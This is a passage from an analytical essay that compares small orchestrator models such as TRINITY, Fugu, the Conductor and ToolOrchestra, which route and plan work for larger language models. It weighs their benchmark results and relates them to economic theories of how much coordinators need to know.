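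It is also an easy distinction, and the ablation table gives a rough idea of how well a coordinator could do with it. GPT-5 was the best fixed model on LiveCodeBench and MMLU, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on MATH500 and RLPR. Assigning the models by benchmark in this way, while leaving the roles to the coordinator, would have averaged 69.08, only 1.36 points below the full system. Choosing the models after seeing the scores inflates that average a little, but most of what TRINITY gains from having several models could come from a four-entry table like Lee's.

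The coordinator also appears to make finer choices within a single benchmark, where it does not always call the same model. A linear classifier could predict its choice from the hidden state 84% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 54% on RLPR. Xu and colleagues note that TRINITY's advantage was larger on the benchmarks where its choices were easier to predict. But the classifier predicted only which model the coordinator would call, which may not have been the right one. A coordinator could choose consistently without improving accuracy.

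A better test is to compare TRINITY with a plain router built on the same small model. Xu and colleagues trained such a router on the labels described above. It uses Qwen's hidden states and the same kind of head as TRINITY to choose one model per question, and its scores average 66.1. The fairest comparison is with the version of TRINITY that also leaves Qwen's weights unchanged, which averaged 67.85. By this measure, using several turns and three roles adds less than two points to ordinary routing.

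### How favourable was the test?

Xu and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the model pool together, searching for the combination in which using the best model for each benchmark would reduce errors most compared with using one model for everything. This is a reasonable way to find out whether coordination can work at all, but it also means that no model dominates across the four training benchmarks. A developer whose tasks all suit the same model should expect less benefit from coordination.

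The main comparison also held the single models back, because every model in the pool was limited to 4,096 tokens per answer and used minimal reasoning effort. Lifting the token limit on LiveCodeBench raised TRINITY's score from about 61% to 86%, a gain roughly ten times as large as what TRINITY added to GPT-5's score.

To allow for TRINITY's five turns, Xu and colleagues also tested the single models with a limit of 20,000 tokens. GPT-5 had the same allowance as TRINITY but used far less of it, averaging 221 tokens per question on MATH500 compared with TRINITY's 2,853. Even when GPT-5 had to review its own answer over five turns, it averaged only 577. Writing less can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower score, though, because it averaged 5,142 tokens per question when reviewing its answers.

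On the MMLU benchmark, Xu and colleagues matched TRINITY by asking Gemini each question five times and taking the most common answer. This scored 91.57%, against TRINITY's 91.56%. The method only works where answers come from a short list, so it can't replace TRINITY on programming problems.

All eight benchmarks consist mostly of self-contained questions that a strong model can attempt in one reply. Five turns are enough for them, and the transcript stays short enough for every model to read in full. In a software project that lasts for days, however, the plan may go wrong halfway, and someone has to notice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: TRINITY can devise a plan that involves tools but cannot carry it out. People also designed the three roles and wrote their prompts, so the coordinator did not have to learn that dividing a job into planning, working and checking is useful.

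### Fugu

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial successor to TRINITY that can use tools. Fugu keeps TRINITY's design, including the head that reads hidden states, but drops the roles. At each turn, its coordinator only picks a model, which then acts as a worker. Sakana AI says it made this change for speed, because a smaller set of choices keeps the decision simple and the delay short.

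Training has two stages. In the first, every model in the pool answers each question several times, and the coordinator learns to favour those with the highest average scores. The second stage applies the same evolutionary search as TRINITY to coding sessions in which models edit files, run programs and respond to errors. Sakana AI found that these sessions revealed differences that ordinary test scores don't show. Some models produced good plans but were unreliable with tools, and some with lower reasoning scores were steadier in a long session.

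The results are mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fugu scored 80.2% and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 78.2%. Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and brought in Opus at critical points in debugging, which a table of task types could not do. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Fugu scored 59.0% and Opus, which was in its pool, scored 69.2%. A router that always chose Opus should have done about ten points better than Fugu. Some of that gap, and perhaps all of the lead on Terminal-Bench, may come from differences in test conditions, because Sakana AI used the model providers' own scores where available.

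Outsiders can check less of Fugu than of TRINITY. Xu and colleagues released TRINITY's code and trained weights. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, an independent technical inspection, reports that Fugu's public repository only installs access to a closed service. The Decoder points out that Sakana's announcement leaves out how much the orchestration adds to token use and cost.

Fugu's coordinator cannot assign a model to plan, but coding sessions still need planning, so the models it calls must plan during their own turns. TRINITY's coordinator can assign planning, which helps slightly on tasks that can be divided. In both systems, the models in the pool divide the task. This answers part of Ngo's objection, at least for short tasks, because the component that allocates the work does not also have to work out how to divide it. The coordinator has to identify when a plan would help and which model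 should write it. Sakana AI has also taken the opposite approach in Fugu-Ultra, a slower version whose coordinator writes the subtasks itself, using a method called the Conductor.

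## Can a small model divide the task and write the instructions itself?

The Conductor is a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes plans for larger models to carry out. Sakana AI published it in December 2025 and gave it the same pool of seven models as TRINITY. Unlike TRINITY's coordinator, the Conductor divides the task itself and writes the instructions for each model.

One of the Conductor's plans answers a simple question about show tickets that cost $20 each. Susan buys four at a 25% discount, Pam buys five at a 30% discount, and the user wants to know how much more Pam pays. The Conductor instructed one model to calculate Susan's cost, a second to calculate Pam's, and a third to find the difference. The first two worked without each other's results, and the third received both. Susan pays $60 and Pam pays $70, so the answer is $10.

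The Conductor first writes a short passage of reasoning, then three lists of equal length: the instructions, the worker for each instruction, and whether that worker may read the earlier results. A plan can have up to five steps. A program sends the instructions to the workers in order, and the last worker's answer goes to the user. In the basic version, the Conductor writes the whole plan before any worker has answered, so it cannot change the plan if a step goes wrong.

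### Learning to write plans

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model, the Conductor, on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. This method needs no examples of good instructions for those problems. For each problem, the Conductor wrote 64 plans and the workers carried them out. A plan earned 1 point if the final answer was right, 0.5 if the program could read the plan but the answer was wrong, and 0 if the program could not read the plan.

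The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each plan's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose 16 of the 64 plans lead to a right answer and the other 48 are readable but fail. The average reward is 0.625, so the successful plans are 0.375 above it and the failures 0.125 below. The algorithm then makes the Conductor more likely to write plans like the successful ones. Training took 200 rounds of four problems each, or 51,200 plans.

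The Conductor could identify the workers only by the labels "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on, so it had to learn their strengths from the results. However, its prompt gave it some help with planning by including four sample plans for other kinds of problems. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a version without these samples, it scored 54.9% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, compared with 64.3% for the version with them.

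The main results compare the Conductor with its three strongest workers, all with generous limits on reasoning and answer length. The first four benchmarks use new questions of the kinds the Conductor trained on, and the other three are unfamiliar to it.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 96.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
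| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 36.7 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 46.5 | 67.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| Average | 65.7 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

The Conductor came first on every benchmark and beat GPT-5 by 2.5 points on average. Some of that lead comes from having several models to choose from. Using the best worker for each benchmark on all its questions would have given an average of 75.8, which is 1.5 points below the Conductor. The Conductor's lead on AIME was less than one problem out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, it answered about five more of the 198 questions correctly than Gemini did.

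Nielsen and colleagues also tested the Conductor under the same tight limits as TRINITY. It averaged 72.4% on the four familiar benchmarks, and TRINITY averaged 70.4%. On AIME, it solved 20 of the 30 problems, while TRINITY solved 15. But with the limits lifted, TRINITY scored higher on LiveCodeBench, with 86.2% against the Conductor's 83.9%. Writing its own instructions seems to give the Conductor a modest advantage overall, although the two systems also differ in size and training.

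### Two sizes that chose the same workers

Nielsen and colleagues trained a second Conductor with 3 billion parameters, using the same method, to find out how much the coordinator's size matters. During training, both versions came to call the workers in the same proportions, mostly GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. The 7-billion-parameter version still scored higher on LiveCodeBench, which they attribute to better instructions.

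The paper gives an example of a poor plan by the smaller Conductor. The task was to find term 2,002 of a sequence of complex numbers in which each term is calculated from the previous one. The user wanted the final result without an explanation. The smaller Conductor copied this requirement into its instruction to the first worker, then asked a second worker to verify the answer.

The sequence repeats every three terms, so term 2,002 is the same as term 1. If the first worker had explained this, the second could have checked it in a few lines. But the first worker had orders to leave out its reasoning, so the second had to solve the problem again. The choice of workers may have been good, but the instruction made them less useful to each other.

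Both versions of the Conductor chose similar workers, so the smaller one's lower score suggests that it was worse at specification, which means saying what each worker should do. This suggests that 3 billion parameters are enough to learn which workers are good, but writing instructions for them benefits from a larger model. The result fits the evidence that routers gain little from added size when they only select.

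However, the experiment compares only two model sizes on one benchmark. The two versions called each worker equally often overall, but this doesn't show that they chose equally well for each problem. Two coordinators could each send half the problems to GPT-5 and half to Gemini, yet one of them could send the wrong half to each. The plans may also have differed in the number of steps, their order, or which results the workers could see. Nielsen and colleagues identified the instructions as the cause by reading sample plans. A stronger test would have the smaller model choose the workers and the larger one write the instructions, then swap the two jobs.

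#### Taking the instructions away

To test the instructions more directly, Nielsen and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Conductor to choose the workers and what each could read, but not to write instructions. Every worker received the same request, "Solve the user question". The table gives the results under tight limits.

| Version | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench | Average |
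|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Conductor | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| No written instructions | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 | 70.5 |

Removing the instructions lowered the score on LiveCodeBench by 5.7 points and on each of the other benchmarks by less than one point. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that instructions help most with programming problems because these come with many constraints and formatting rules, whereas the other questions are usually a few sentences long. The LiveCodeBench difference is probably real but not certain, since the full Conductor's score there has a standard error of two points.

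Without instructions, the Conductor's average was almost exactly the same as TRINITY's 70.4. TRINITY's coordinator is less than a tenth of the Conductor's size, though it can also assign three fixed roles. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if a larger coordinator helps mainly with writing instructions.

However, Nielsen and colleagues also tested the Conductor's plans with GPT-5 carrying out every step. This averaged 69.8% on AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 answering alone and 72.9% for the full system. On these benchmarks, dividing the task and writing instructions therefore added only about one point, while choosing among workers added about three. The evidence that specification helps therefore comes mostly from LiveCodeBench.

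Many of the instructions are also fairly generic. For a hard problem about finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network, the Conductor wrote instructions for five workers in turn to understand the problem, analyse the network, develop a strategy, write the code and test it. With small changes, this plan would suit almost any programming problem, and it still left the workers to find the method.

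Sometimes the Conductor hands over the planning too. In one programming example, it asked Gemini to break the problem into subtasks and told the next worker to follow Gemini's plan. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication". TRINITY relies on the same method, but the Conductor came to use it without a fixed planning role. A model that can write a plan may still do better by asking a stronger model for one.

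### Deciding after each result

An orchestrator can choose one step at a time instead of committing to a whole plan. In *ToolOrchestra* (November 2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to direct other models and ordinary software tools in this way.

At each turn, the orchestrator reads the record so far, reasons about what to do next, and calls a tool. The tool may be a web search, a search of local files, a Python interpreter, or another LLM. When the orchestrator calls an LLM, it also writes the request. The result is added to the record, so the orchestrator can try another approach if a search finds nothing or a calculation fails. The process can continue for up to 50 turns.

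Its training scores each attempt separately for correctness, cost, speed and the number of times it used each tool. The training program rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts, weights them by the user's preferences, and adds them up to get the reward. A failed attempt gets a reward of 0, however cheap it was.

Suppose three successful attempts cost 2, 6 and 10 cents, and the failed ones cost between 2 and 10 cents. After rescaling, the successful attempts get cost scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the user weights correctness at 1 and cost at 0.5, their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The orchestrator thus learns to prefer cheaper ways of getting the right answer, but never learns to prefer a failed attempt to a successful one because it is cheaper.

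The weights can also favour particular tools. In one training example, a company employee with confidential files wants to avoid sending data to outside services, so the weights favour local search and models that can run on the company's own computers. Su and colleagues also varied the prices and the available tools during training to prepare the orchestrator for different users.

The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. GPT-5, which could use web search and code tools but couldn't call other models, scored 35.1%. On FRAMES, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the orchestrator scored 76.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the orchestrator cost 9.2 cents per question and GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents.

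τ²-Bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers of airlines, shops and phone companies by calling the right functions. The orchestrator scored 80.2% and called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps, while GPT-5 working by itself scored 77.7%. The lead depends on the test set-up, however. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on the same benchmark, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

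Newer models have since beaten all these scores and the Conductor's. The comparisons between orchestrators are still informative because they use the same workers.

### Stronger models can be worse orchestrators

Before training anything, Su and colleagues asked two existing models to act as orchestrators on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both could call the same four models and were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. GPT-5 chose itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases. Neither made much use of the two cheaper Qwen models.

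In the main experiments, six untrained orchestrators and the trained one had a larger set of tools. The table's second column shows how each model did on Humanity's Last Exam alone, without tools. The remaining columns show its results when it orchestrated the same set of models and tools.

| Orchestrator | Humanity's Last Exam, alone | Humanity's Last Exam, orchestrating | τ²-Bench, orchestrating | GPT-5 calls per task |
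|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 30.6 | 72.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 3.6 | 25.8 | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 19.7 | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 32.8 | 75.6 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 34.6 | 76.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 62.3 | 2.7 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | – | 37.1 | 80.2 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 was by far the best at answering the questions alone but one of the worst orchestrators. It called GPT-5-mini about twice as often as it called GPT-5, so much of the work went to a weaker model. Llama-3.3-70B also relied on a weaker model, mostly calling another copy of itself. Qwen3-8B was a much better orchestrator than either because it kept calling GPT-5.

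The untrained orchestrators' scores therefore depend heavily on which models they called. But three of them called GPT-5 almost equally often, which allows a rough comparison of their other skills. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-8B scored 30.6%, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 32.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 34.6%. The order was the same on τ²-Bench, but the two larger models swapped places on FRAMES. As in the Conductor's size comparison, the stronger models did somewhat better with a similar amount of help from the best worker. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three also differed in how they used other tools.

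Training changed the result far more than model size did. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 6.5 points and cut its average cost by two-thirds. The trained model called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, down from six before training, and spread the rest of the work among GPT-5-mini, a Qwen model and the search tools.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they replaced their Conductor with frontier models that had not been trained for the role. Even with only the three strongest workers available, GPT-5 scored 67.4% on LiveCodeBench as the planner and Gemini scored 70.3%, compared with 83.9% for the trained Conductor. GPT-5 would have scored higher by answering the questions itself. Both planners gave work to Claude without accounting for its weakness on these problems. On GPQA Diamond, however, Gemini planned as well as the Conductor.

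These experiments show that a strong model does not automatically use other models well. But as in TRINITY's comparison with Gemini, only the small coordinators had been trained on the workers' results. The experiments did not include a frontier model with the same training. If general ability helps with writing instructions, such a model could learn which workers to call and also write better plans.

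ToolOrchestra also leaves open how much the small model divides the work. The model by itself scores 3.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 4.7% with search and code tools, so its 37.1% cannot come mainly from its own knowledge. It might break a question into parts and combine the results, or it might forward most of the question to a stronger model and check a fact or two. Su and colleagues count the calls to each tool but do not test how much the small model's written requests contribute.

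### Longer tasks

Exam questions are a poor test of planning because a strong model can often answer them in one attempt. For *E³-Orch*, the system that works towards one intermediate objective at a time, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained orchestrators with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested both on tasks that take many steps, using the same workers.

| Benchmark | Task | 3 billion | 7 billion |
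|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text-based simulation | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product that meets a request | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| GAIA | Research using the web, files and other tools | 15.2 | 20.5 |
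| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 5.1 | 7.8 |

The larger orchestrator did better on all seven benchmarks, by 3.8 points on average. The gaps are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. This evidence is broader than the Conductor's, which comes from a single benchmark, and it includes the longer tasks, where planning should matter most.

The choice of workers can't explain much of the difference, because both workers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different limits on how much text they could handle, although one was listed to the orchestrator as more capable and more expensive. Most of the advantage must therefore come from the orchestrator's other jobs, which include setting objectives, dividing them into subtasks, writing the instructions and combining the results. The experiment doesn't show which of these improved, and a larger model might also have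 corrected more of the workers' mistakes when it wrote the final answer.

An orchestrator doesn't have to be as strong as its workers, although a larger model orchestrates better. The 7-billion-parameter orchestrator was trained with Qwen workers, but Liu and colleagues then gave it GPT-5-mini workers without retraining it. The system scored 45.7% on GAIA, while GPT-5-mini alone scored 29.1% in a loop of reasoning and tool use. Qwen2.5-7B, the orchestrator's base model, scored only 3.1% in the same loop.

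That is a large gain from a coordinator much weaker than its workers. In *AOrchestra*, a weak coordinator also improved on what its worker could do alone. The GPT-5-mini system also had more calls to find the answer, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a debate among several copies of GPT-5-mini, which uses extra calls without a trained orchestrator, reached 32.5% on GAIA.

#### Planning again as the work proceeds

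Liu and colleagues also tested an orchestrator that had to plan the entire task at the start, as the basic Conductor does. Average scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 points in the household and shopping tasks, and 3.9 points in research. The workers also produced 27% to 85% more text, after weighting for cost. Small orchestrators seem to do much better when they only have to plan a short way ahead.

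The Conductor also benefits from a chance to revise its plan. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that could read the final answer and either accept it or write another plan. This raised its score on BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0%, or about three more problems out of 148. GPT-5 did worse than expected on that benchmark, and the Conductor's second plans relied more on Claude and Gemini.

These results partly support Richard Ngo's argument that someone directing a complex task must keep revising an overall view of it. Revising the plan clearly helps, but a model with 7 billion parameters can do some of that revision, at least when a written record of the work fits in its input. By the end of training, *E³-Orch* took about 27 steps per task, far fewer than a project lasting several days would need.

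### Dividing the work without knowing the workers

An orchestrator trained on a fixed pool of models learns general skills together with facts about those models. The Conductor, for example, has to learn how to divide a programming problem and also that Model 2 is good at writing code. If the pool changes, what it learned about Model 2 may become useless. To address this, Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor further with random subsets of the pool. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) instead splits the coordinator into a planner and a matcher.

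The planner is a language model that first divides the task into subtasks without any information about the workers. The matcher then estimates how well the available workers suit each subtask. It sends the planner six numbers per subtask, including the estimated strength of the best worker and how much the others could add, but doesn't identify the workers. The planner uses these numbers to decide whether to use one worker, combine several answers, hold a debate, have one worker choose among answers, or have other workers review a first attempt. Finally, the matcher assigns particular workers.

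The matcher works much like a nearest-neighbour router, with a fixed set of test tasks in place of past queries. To score a worker for a new subtask, it gives more weight to test tasks that resemble the subtask and adds up the weights of those the worker solved. If three relevant tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a worker solved the first and third, its score is 0.7. A developer can add a new worker by running it on the test tasks, without retraining either part. During use, the matcher also adjusts its estimates based on how well each job turns out.

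The split also makes it easier to learn from failure. A task may fail because the division was bad or because a good division got too little checking. To find out which, Wu and Lu hold the division fixed and try different ways of carrying it out. If a debate succeeds where a single worker failed, the division was workable, and the planner should learn to assign more help to such subtasks.

Wu and Lu report that their system beat earlier automatic orchestrators on tasks including mathematics, programming and tool use, while making fewer worker calls than other trained orchestrators. It also still worked well with entirely new workers. This supports the distinction suggested by the Conductor's two sizes. Past results and simple arithmetic can be enough to choose workers, but the system still uses a language model to divide the task.

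But because of this separation, the planner in Wu and Lu's system cannot change how it divided the task after it receives information about how well the workers fit. It can only assign more workers to a difficult subtask or have them check each other. A human manager who found that nobody on the team could do a particular job might divide the project differently. Some tasks may need a planner that has information about its workers' abilities before it divides the work.

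### Is a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model narrow?

These orchestrators are arguably narrow because they know far less than the systems they direct. Qwen3-8B alone can answer about one in thirty questions on Humanity's Last Exam, but after training it directs a system that answers more than one in three. It is also trained for a limited job, calling tools and other models, and without them it could not achieve most of what it does. The Conductor is even more limited because it can write at most five instructions and cannot carry any of them out.

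Their plans often require little expertise. A model can assign one worker to find a method, another to write the code and a third to test it without being able to write the program itself. In *E³-Orch*, people also supplied much of the planning method through a prompt that instructs the orchestrator to use as few subtasks as possible, choose the cheapest worker that can do each one, and run independent subtasks at the same time. A weak planner can do well if it has good rules and workers that are competent in the subject.

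But an orchestrator that is weak compared with GPT-5 can still have broad knowledge. The Conductor, NVIDIA's orchestrator and *E³-Orch* all started as Qwen models pretrained on large amounts of general text. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 72% of the problems in MATH500 without help. Such a model already has a good deal of knowledge about how to divide a mathematics problem. It can also read a question on law, chemistry or shopping and write an instruction about it.

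The Conductor could not have learned mathematics, programming and English from 960 problems and a score for each plan. Reinforcement learning taught it to apply what it had learned in pretraining. The Conductor depends much more on general knowledge than TRINITY does, because it has to write useful instructions as well as choose from a list.

These models are narrow in only one of the three senses, size, and only compared with their workers. Their possible actions include almost any text, and their knowledge is broad but shallow. The experiments show that a coordinator can be much less capable than the models it directs. They didn't test whether it can do without general competence, because all three systems used orchestrators with general pretraining.

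A fairer test of narrowness would compare two orchestrators of the same size, one pretrained on general text and the other only on text from one field. Both would receive the same orchestration training and direct the same workers. If the specialised model did just as well within its field, broad knowledge would be unnecessary there. Testing both models on tasks from a new field would then show how much the general model's wider knowledge helped.

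## Must a coordinator understand what it coordinates?

Firms often have to direct people who know things their managers don't. A hospital administrator hires surgeons, and a car company buys brakes it could not have designed. Economists and management researchers have developed several theories of how much the people in charge need to know, and three are relevant to AI coordinators. These three differ mainly because each is about a different job.

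### Recognising the value of outside knowledge

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) ask why some firms make better use of outside discoveries than others. They argue that a firm must already have related knowledge to recognise that a discovery is valuable, absorb it and turn it into a product, an ability they call absorptive capacity.

The theory starts with individuals, who remember new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so those with more relevant concepts learn faster. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP. Those who already knew another language, Pascal, did much better than those for whom LISP was the first, partly because the Pascal students better understood what the concepts meant.

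A firm also has to get knowledge to the employees who can use it. If most of the staff can't follow outside research, a few people may become "gatekeepers", who keep up with the research and translate it for their colleagues. This works only if the colleagues have enough background to use the translation.

Gatekeepers can also fail when a field changes quickly and it is unclear which part of the firm could use a discovery. Suppose a food company's gatekeeper reads about a coating that keeps moisture out of cartons and tells the packaging department. The coating would also stop powder from sticking inside the factory's pipes, but the gatekeeper doesn't know that the pipes clog. In these conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside information.

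A router does half of a gatekeeper's job, since it directs queries but doesn't translate them. An orchestrator that writes instructions does both, so the theory predicts that it needs more related knowledge than a router. The Conductor's two sizes fit this prediction, because they called the same workers equally often but the larger one seemed to write better instructions. The theory also implies that a coordinator needs less knowledge if its workers have more, which may be why the Conductor's rather generic instructions worked as well as they did.

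Besides technical knowledge, Cohen and Levinthal consider it critical to know who knows what and who can help with which problem. A router's record of past scores contains almost only this second kind of knowledge. People in a firm usually pick up both kinds together by working with colleagues, so Cohen and Levinthal had no reason to ask how well a coordinator could do with only one.

The evidence for the theory is also indirect. Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms' research spending responds to how much there is to learn in their industry and how hard it is to learn. Such a test can show that firms find absorptive capacity worth paying for, but not the minimum a coordinator needs.

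### Passing on the hard problems

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes a firm in which nobody needs to know everything, because people can ask for help. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems. When they cannot solve a problem, they pass it to a specialist, who may pass it on to someone who can solve rarer problems. Few problems reach the top, so the firm needs few people there.

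The model turns on how much of the experts' time these questions take. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a fraction q of them, and each question takes up a fraction h of an expert's day. A worker then uses h(1 − q) of an expert's day on average, so one expert can support

1 / (h(1 − q))

workers. If workers solve 90% of their problems and each question takes a fifth of a day, one expert can support 50 workers. If better communication halves the time per question, the same expert can support 50 workers who solve only 80% of their problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of later work on the model, draw the general conclusion that cheaper communication makes workers' own knowledge less useful. Cascades follow the same logic. If the price of the strong model halves, the operator can escalate twice as many queries for the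 same money, and so can use a weaker model for the first attempt.

A chain like this makes sense only when it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. If people can label the problem, they can send it straight to the right expert, as when a patient with a broken wrist goes to an orthopaedic surgeon. But months of tiredness can fit dozens of illnesses, so a family doctor tries the most likely explanations first and refers the patient if none fits. The chain may waste time on doctors who cannot help, but nobody has to know at the start which one can.

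Routers suit problems that a program can label, and cascades suit the rest. The experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues fit this prediction well. Their router did best when it received the name of each question's benchmark as a label, and their cascades did best on software faults, where the bug reports had no such label.

The routing plateau has a similar explanation. Routers can recognize broad categories of query, such as "programming exercise", but they have not learned categories that identify the queries only one or two models can answer.

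Escalation is harder for LLMs than it is for the workers in Garicano's model. In the model, a worker who can't solve a problem realises this and asks for help, but an LLM can be confidently wrong. A cascade therefore needs a separate check, which may require much of the knowledge that the hierarchy was supposed to make unnecessary at the lower levels.

The model also puts the people with the most knowledge in charge. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg take this idea from the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that people with less knowledge should take direction from those with more, because directing them takes fewer resources than teaching them. A small orchestrator reverses this order, as when the 7-billion-parameter Conductor writes instructions for GPT-5.

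"Direction" can mean deciding who does a job or telling them how to do it. A hospital scheduler decides which surgeon sees which patient, but not how the surgeon operates. TRINITY's small coordinator does much the same, because it assigns the planning to a stronger model. Demsetz's argument is about the second kind of direction, and it implies that instructions from a less knowledgeable coordinator will add little. Nielsen and colleagues found roughly this when they removed the Conductor's instructions, except in programming, where the loss was larger.

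### Knowing more than you make

Aircraft engine makers buy many parts from specialist suppliers. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, found that these firms need to know more than their own production requires. The paper's reasons are that the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds and that the parts affect one another in ways nobody predicted.

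*Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) compares the three firms, called Companies A, B and C, that together hold about 90% of the market for large turbofan engines. One of its two cases is the external gearbox, which carries power from the engine to its accessories. Gearbox technology had been stable for about twenty years, and engineers understood well how the gearbox connected to the rest of the engine. Companies A and C therefore left the design to suppliers and let their own expertise lapse.

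Then the three firms developed much larger engines for the Boeing 777, and the change of scale caused problems that neither the engine makers nor their suppliers could manage. In 1997, bearings seized in one type of gearbox because they lacked lubrication, and two airlines had to ground aircraft. Another airline suspended some transatlantic flights after detectors found debris in a gearbox. Company B's engine performed well, and its supplier belonged to the same industrial group and had kept investing in gearbox technology. Company C's technical director told Prencipe: "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

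Company A's failure is more instructive because the company had worked closely with its supplier, yet good communication did not make up for the knowledge it had lost. The supplier had a financial stake in the engine, and engineers from both firms worked in the same place.

The other case is the control system, which changed from hydraulic and mechanical parts to digital electronics in the 1980s. Company C had always bought its control systems and had little expertise in electronics. It was slower than its rivals to identify the important developments, and it had trouble fitting the new systems into its engines. It caught up by building its own expertise and funding university research, but it never made control systems itself. Its patents covered how the parts of such a system fit together and, above all, what they do. Prencipe argues that Company C needed this understanding to specify,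 assess and test parts that other firms made.

Three firms are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides what they knew. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, also disputes Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt's explanation for the looser ties between engine makers and suppliers. Digital technology entered control systems gradually, before the period to which the three date the change. Engines and control systems had also taken turns improving for decades, so Mukai doubts that uneven progress or unpredictable interactions can explain what happened in the 1980s. This objection weakens the account of the control system more than the lesson from the gearbox, a part that firms lost the ability to integrate even though its technology had hardly changed.

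*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001), a companion paper, sets out when a network of firms needs a well-informed integrator. It classifies products by how fast the underlying technologies change and how predictably the parts interact.

| | Parts interact predictably | Parts interact unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Technology changes slowly | No integrator needed, as with personal computers built from standard parts | An integrator with wide knowledge, as with cars |
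| Technology changes fast | An integrator with wide knowledge, as with new drugs | One firm that does nearly everything, as with mobile phone systems |

In the car industry, unpredictable interactions between parts can matter even though the technology is fairly stable. A car's noise and vibration at a given speed depend on its body, chassis, engine and drive-train together. Even if each supplier delivers a good part, the assembled car may not work properly. Carmakers therefore keep knowledge of parts they no longer make.

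A router that chooses among a fixed set of models for familiar kinds of queries belongs in the top left cell. Each query goes to one model, so no model's work has to fit with another's. A simple table like Lee's can make the choice, and no part of the system has to understand programming or law. But providers replace their models every few months, which moves the router to the bottom left cell. There, the theory predicts that someone has to keep learning what the new models can do.

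Orchestrators also face unpredictable interactions. When the smaller Conductor instructed one worker to leave out its reasoning, the next worker had nothing to check, even though both had followed their instructions. On long tasks, where many results depend on one another, the theory favours one integrated producer. For AI, this would mean a single strong model doing the whole job, or a set of models trained to work together.

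The results so far are mixed. Fugu scored well below Claude Opus 4.8, a member of its own pool, on a set of software engineering tasks, as the theory would predict. But a small *E³-Orch* orchestrator directing copies of GPT-5-mini did much better on research tasks than GPT-5-mini alone. Neither comparison tests the theory directly, because neither measures how much the parts of a task depend on one another.

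### Can a small router recognise a better model?

Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests a more direct test. A provider's new model is outside knowledge that the operator could use. If a router needs related knowledge to recognise its value, a small router should fail to recognise a better model.

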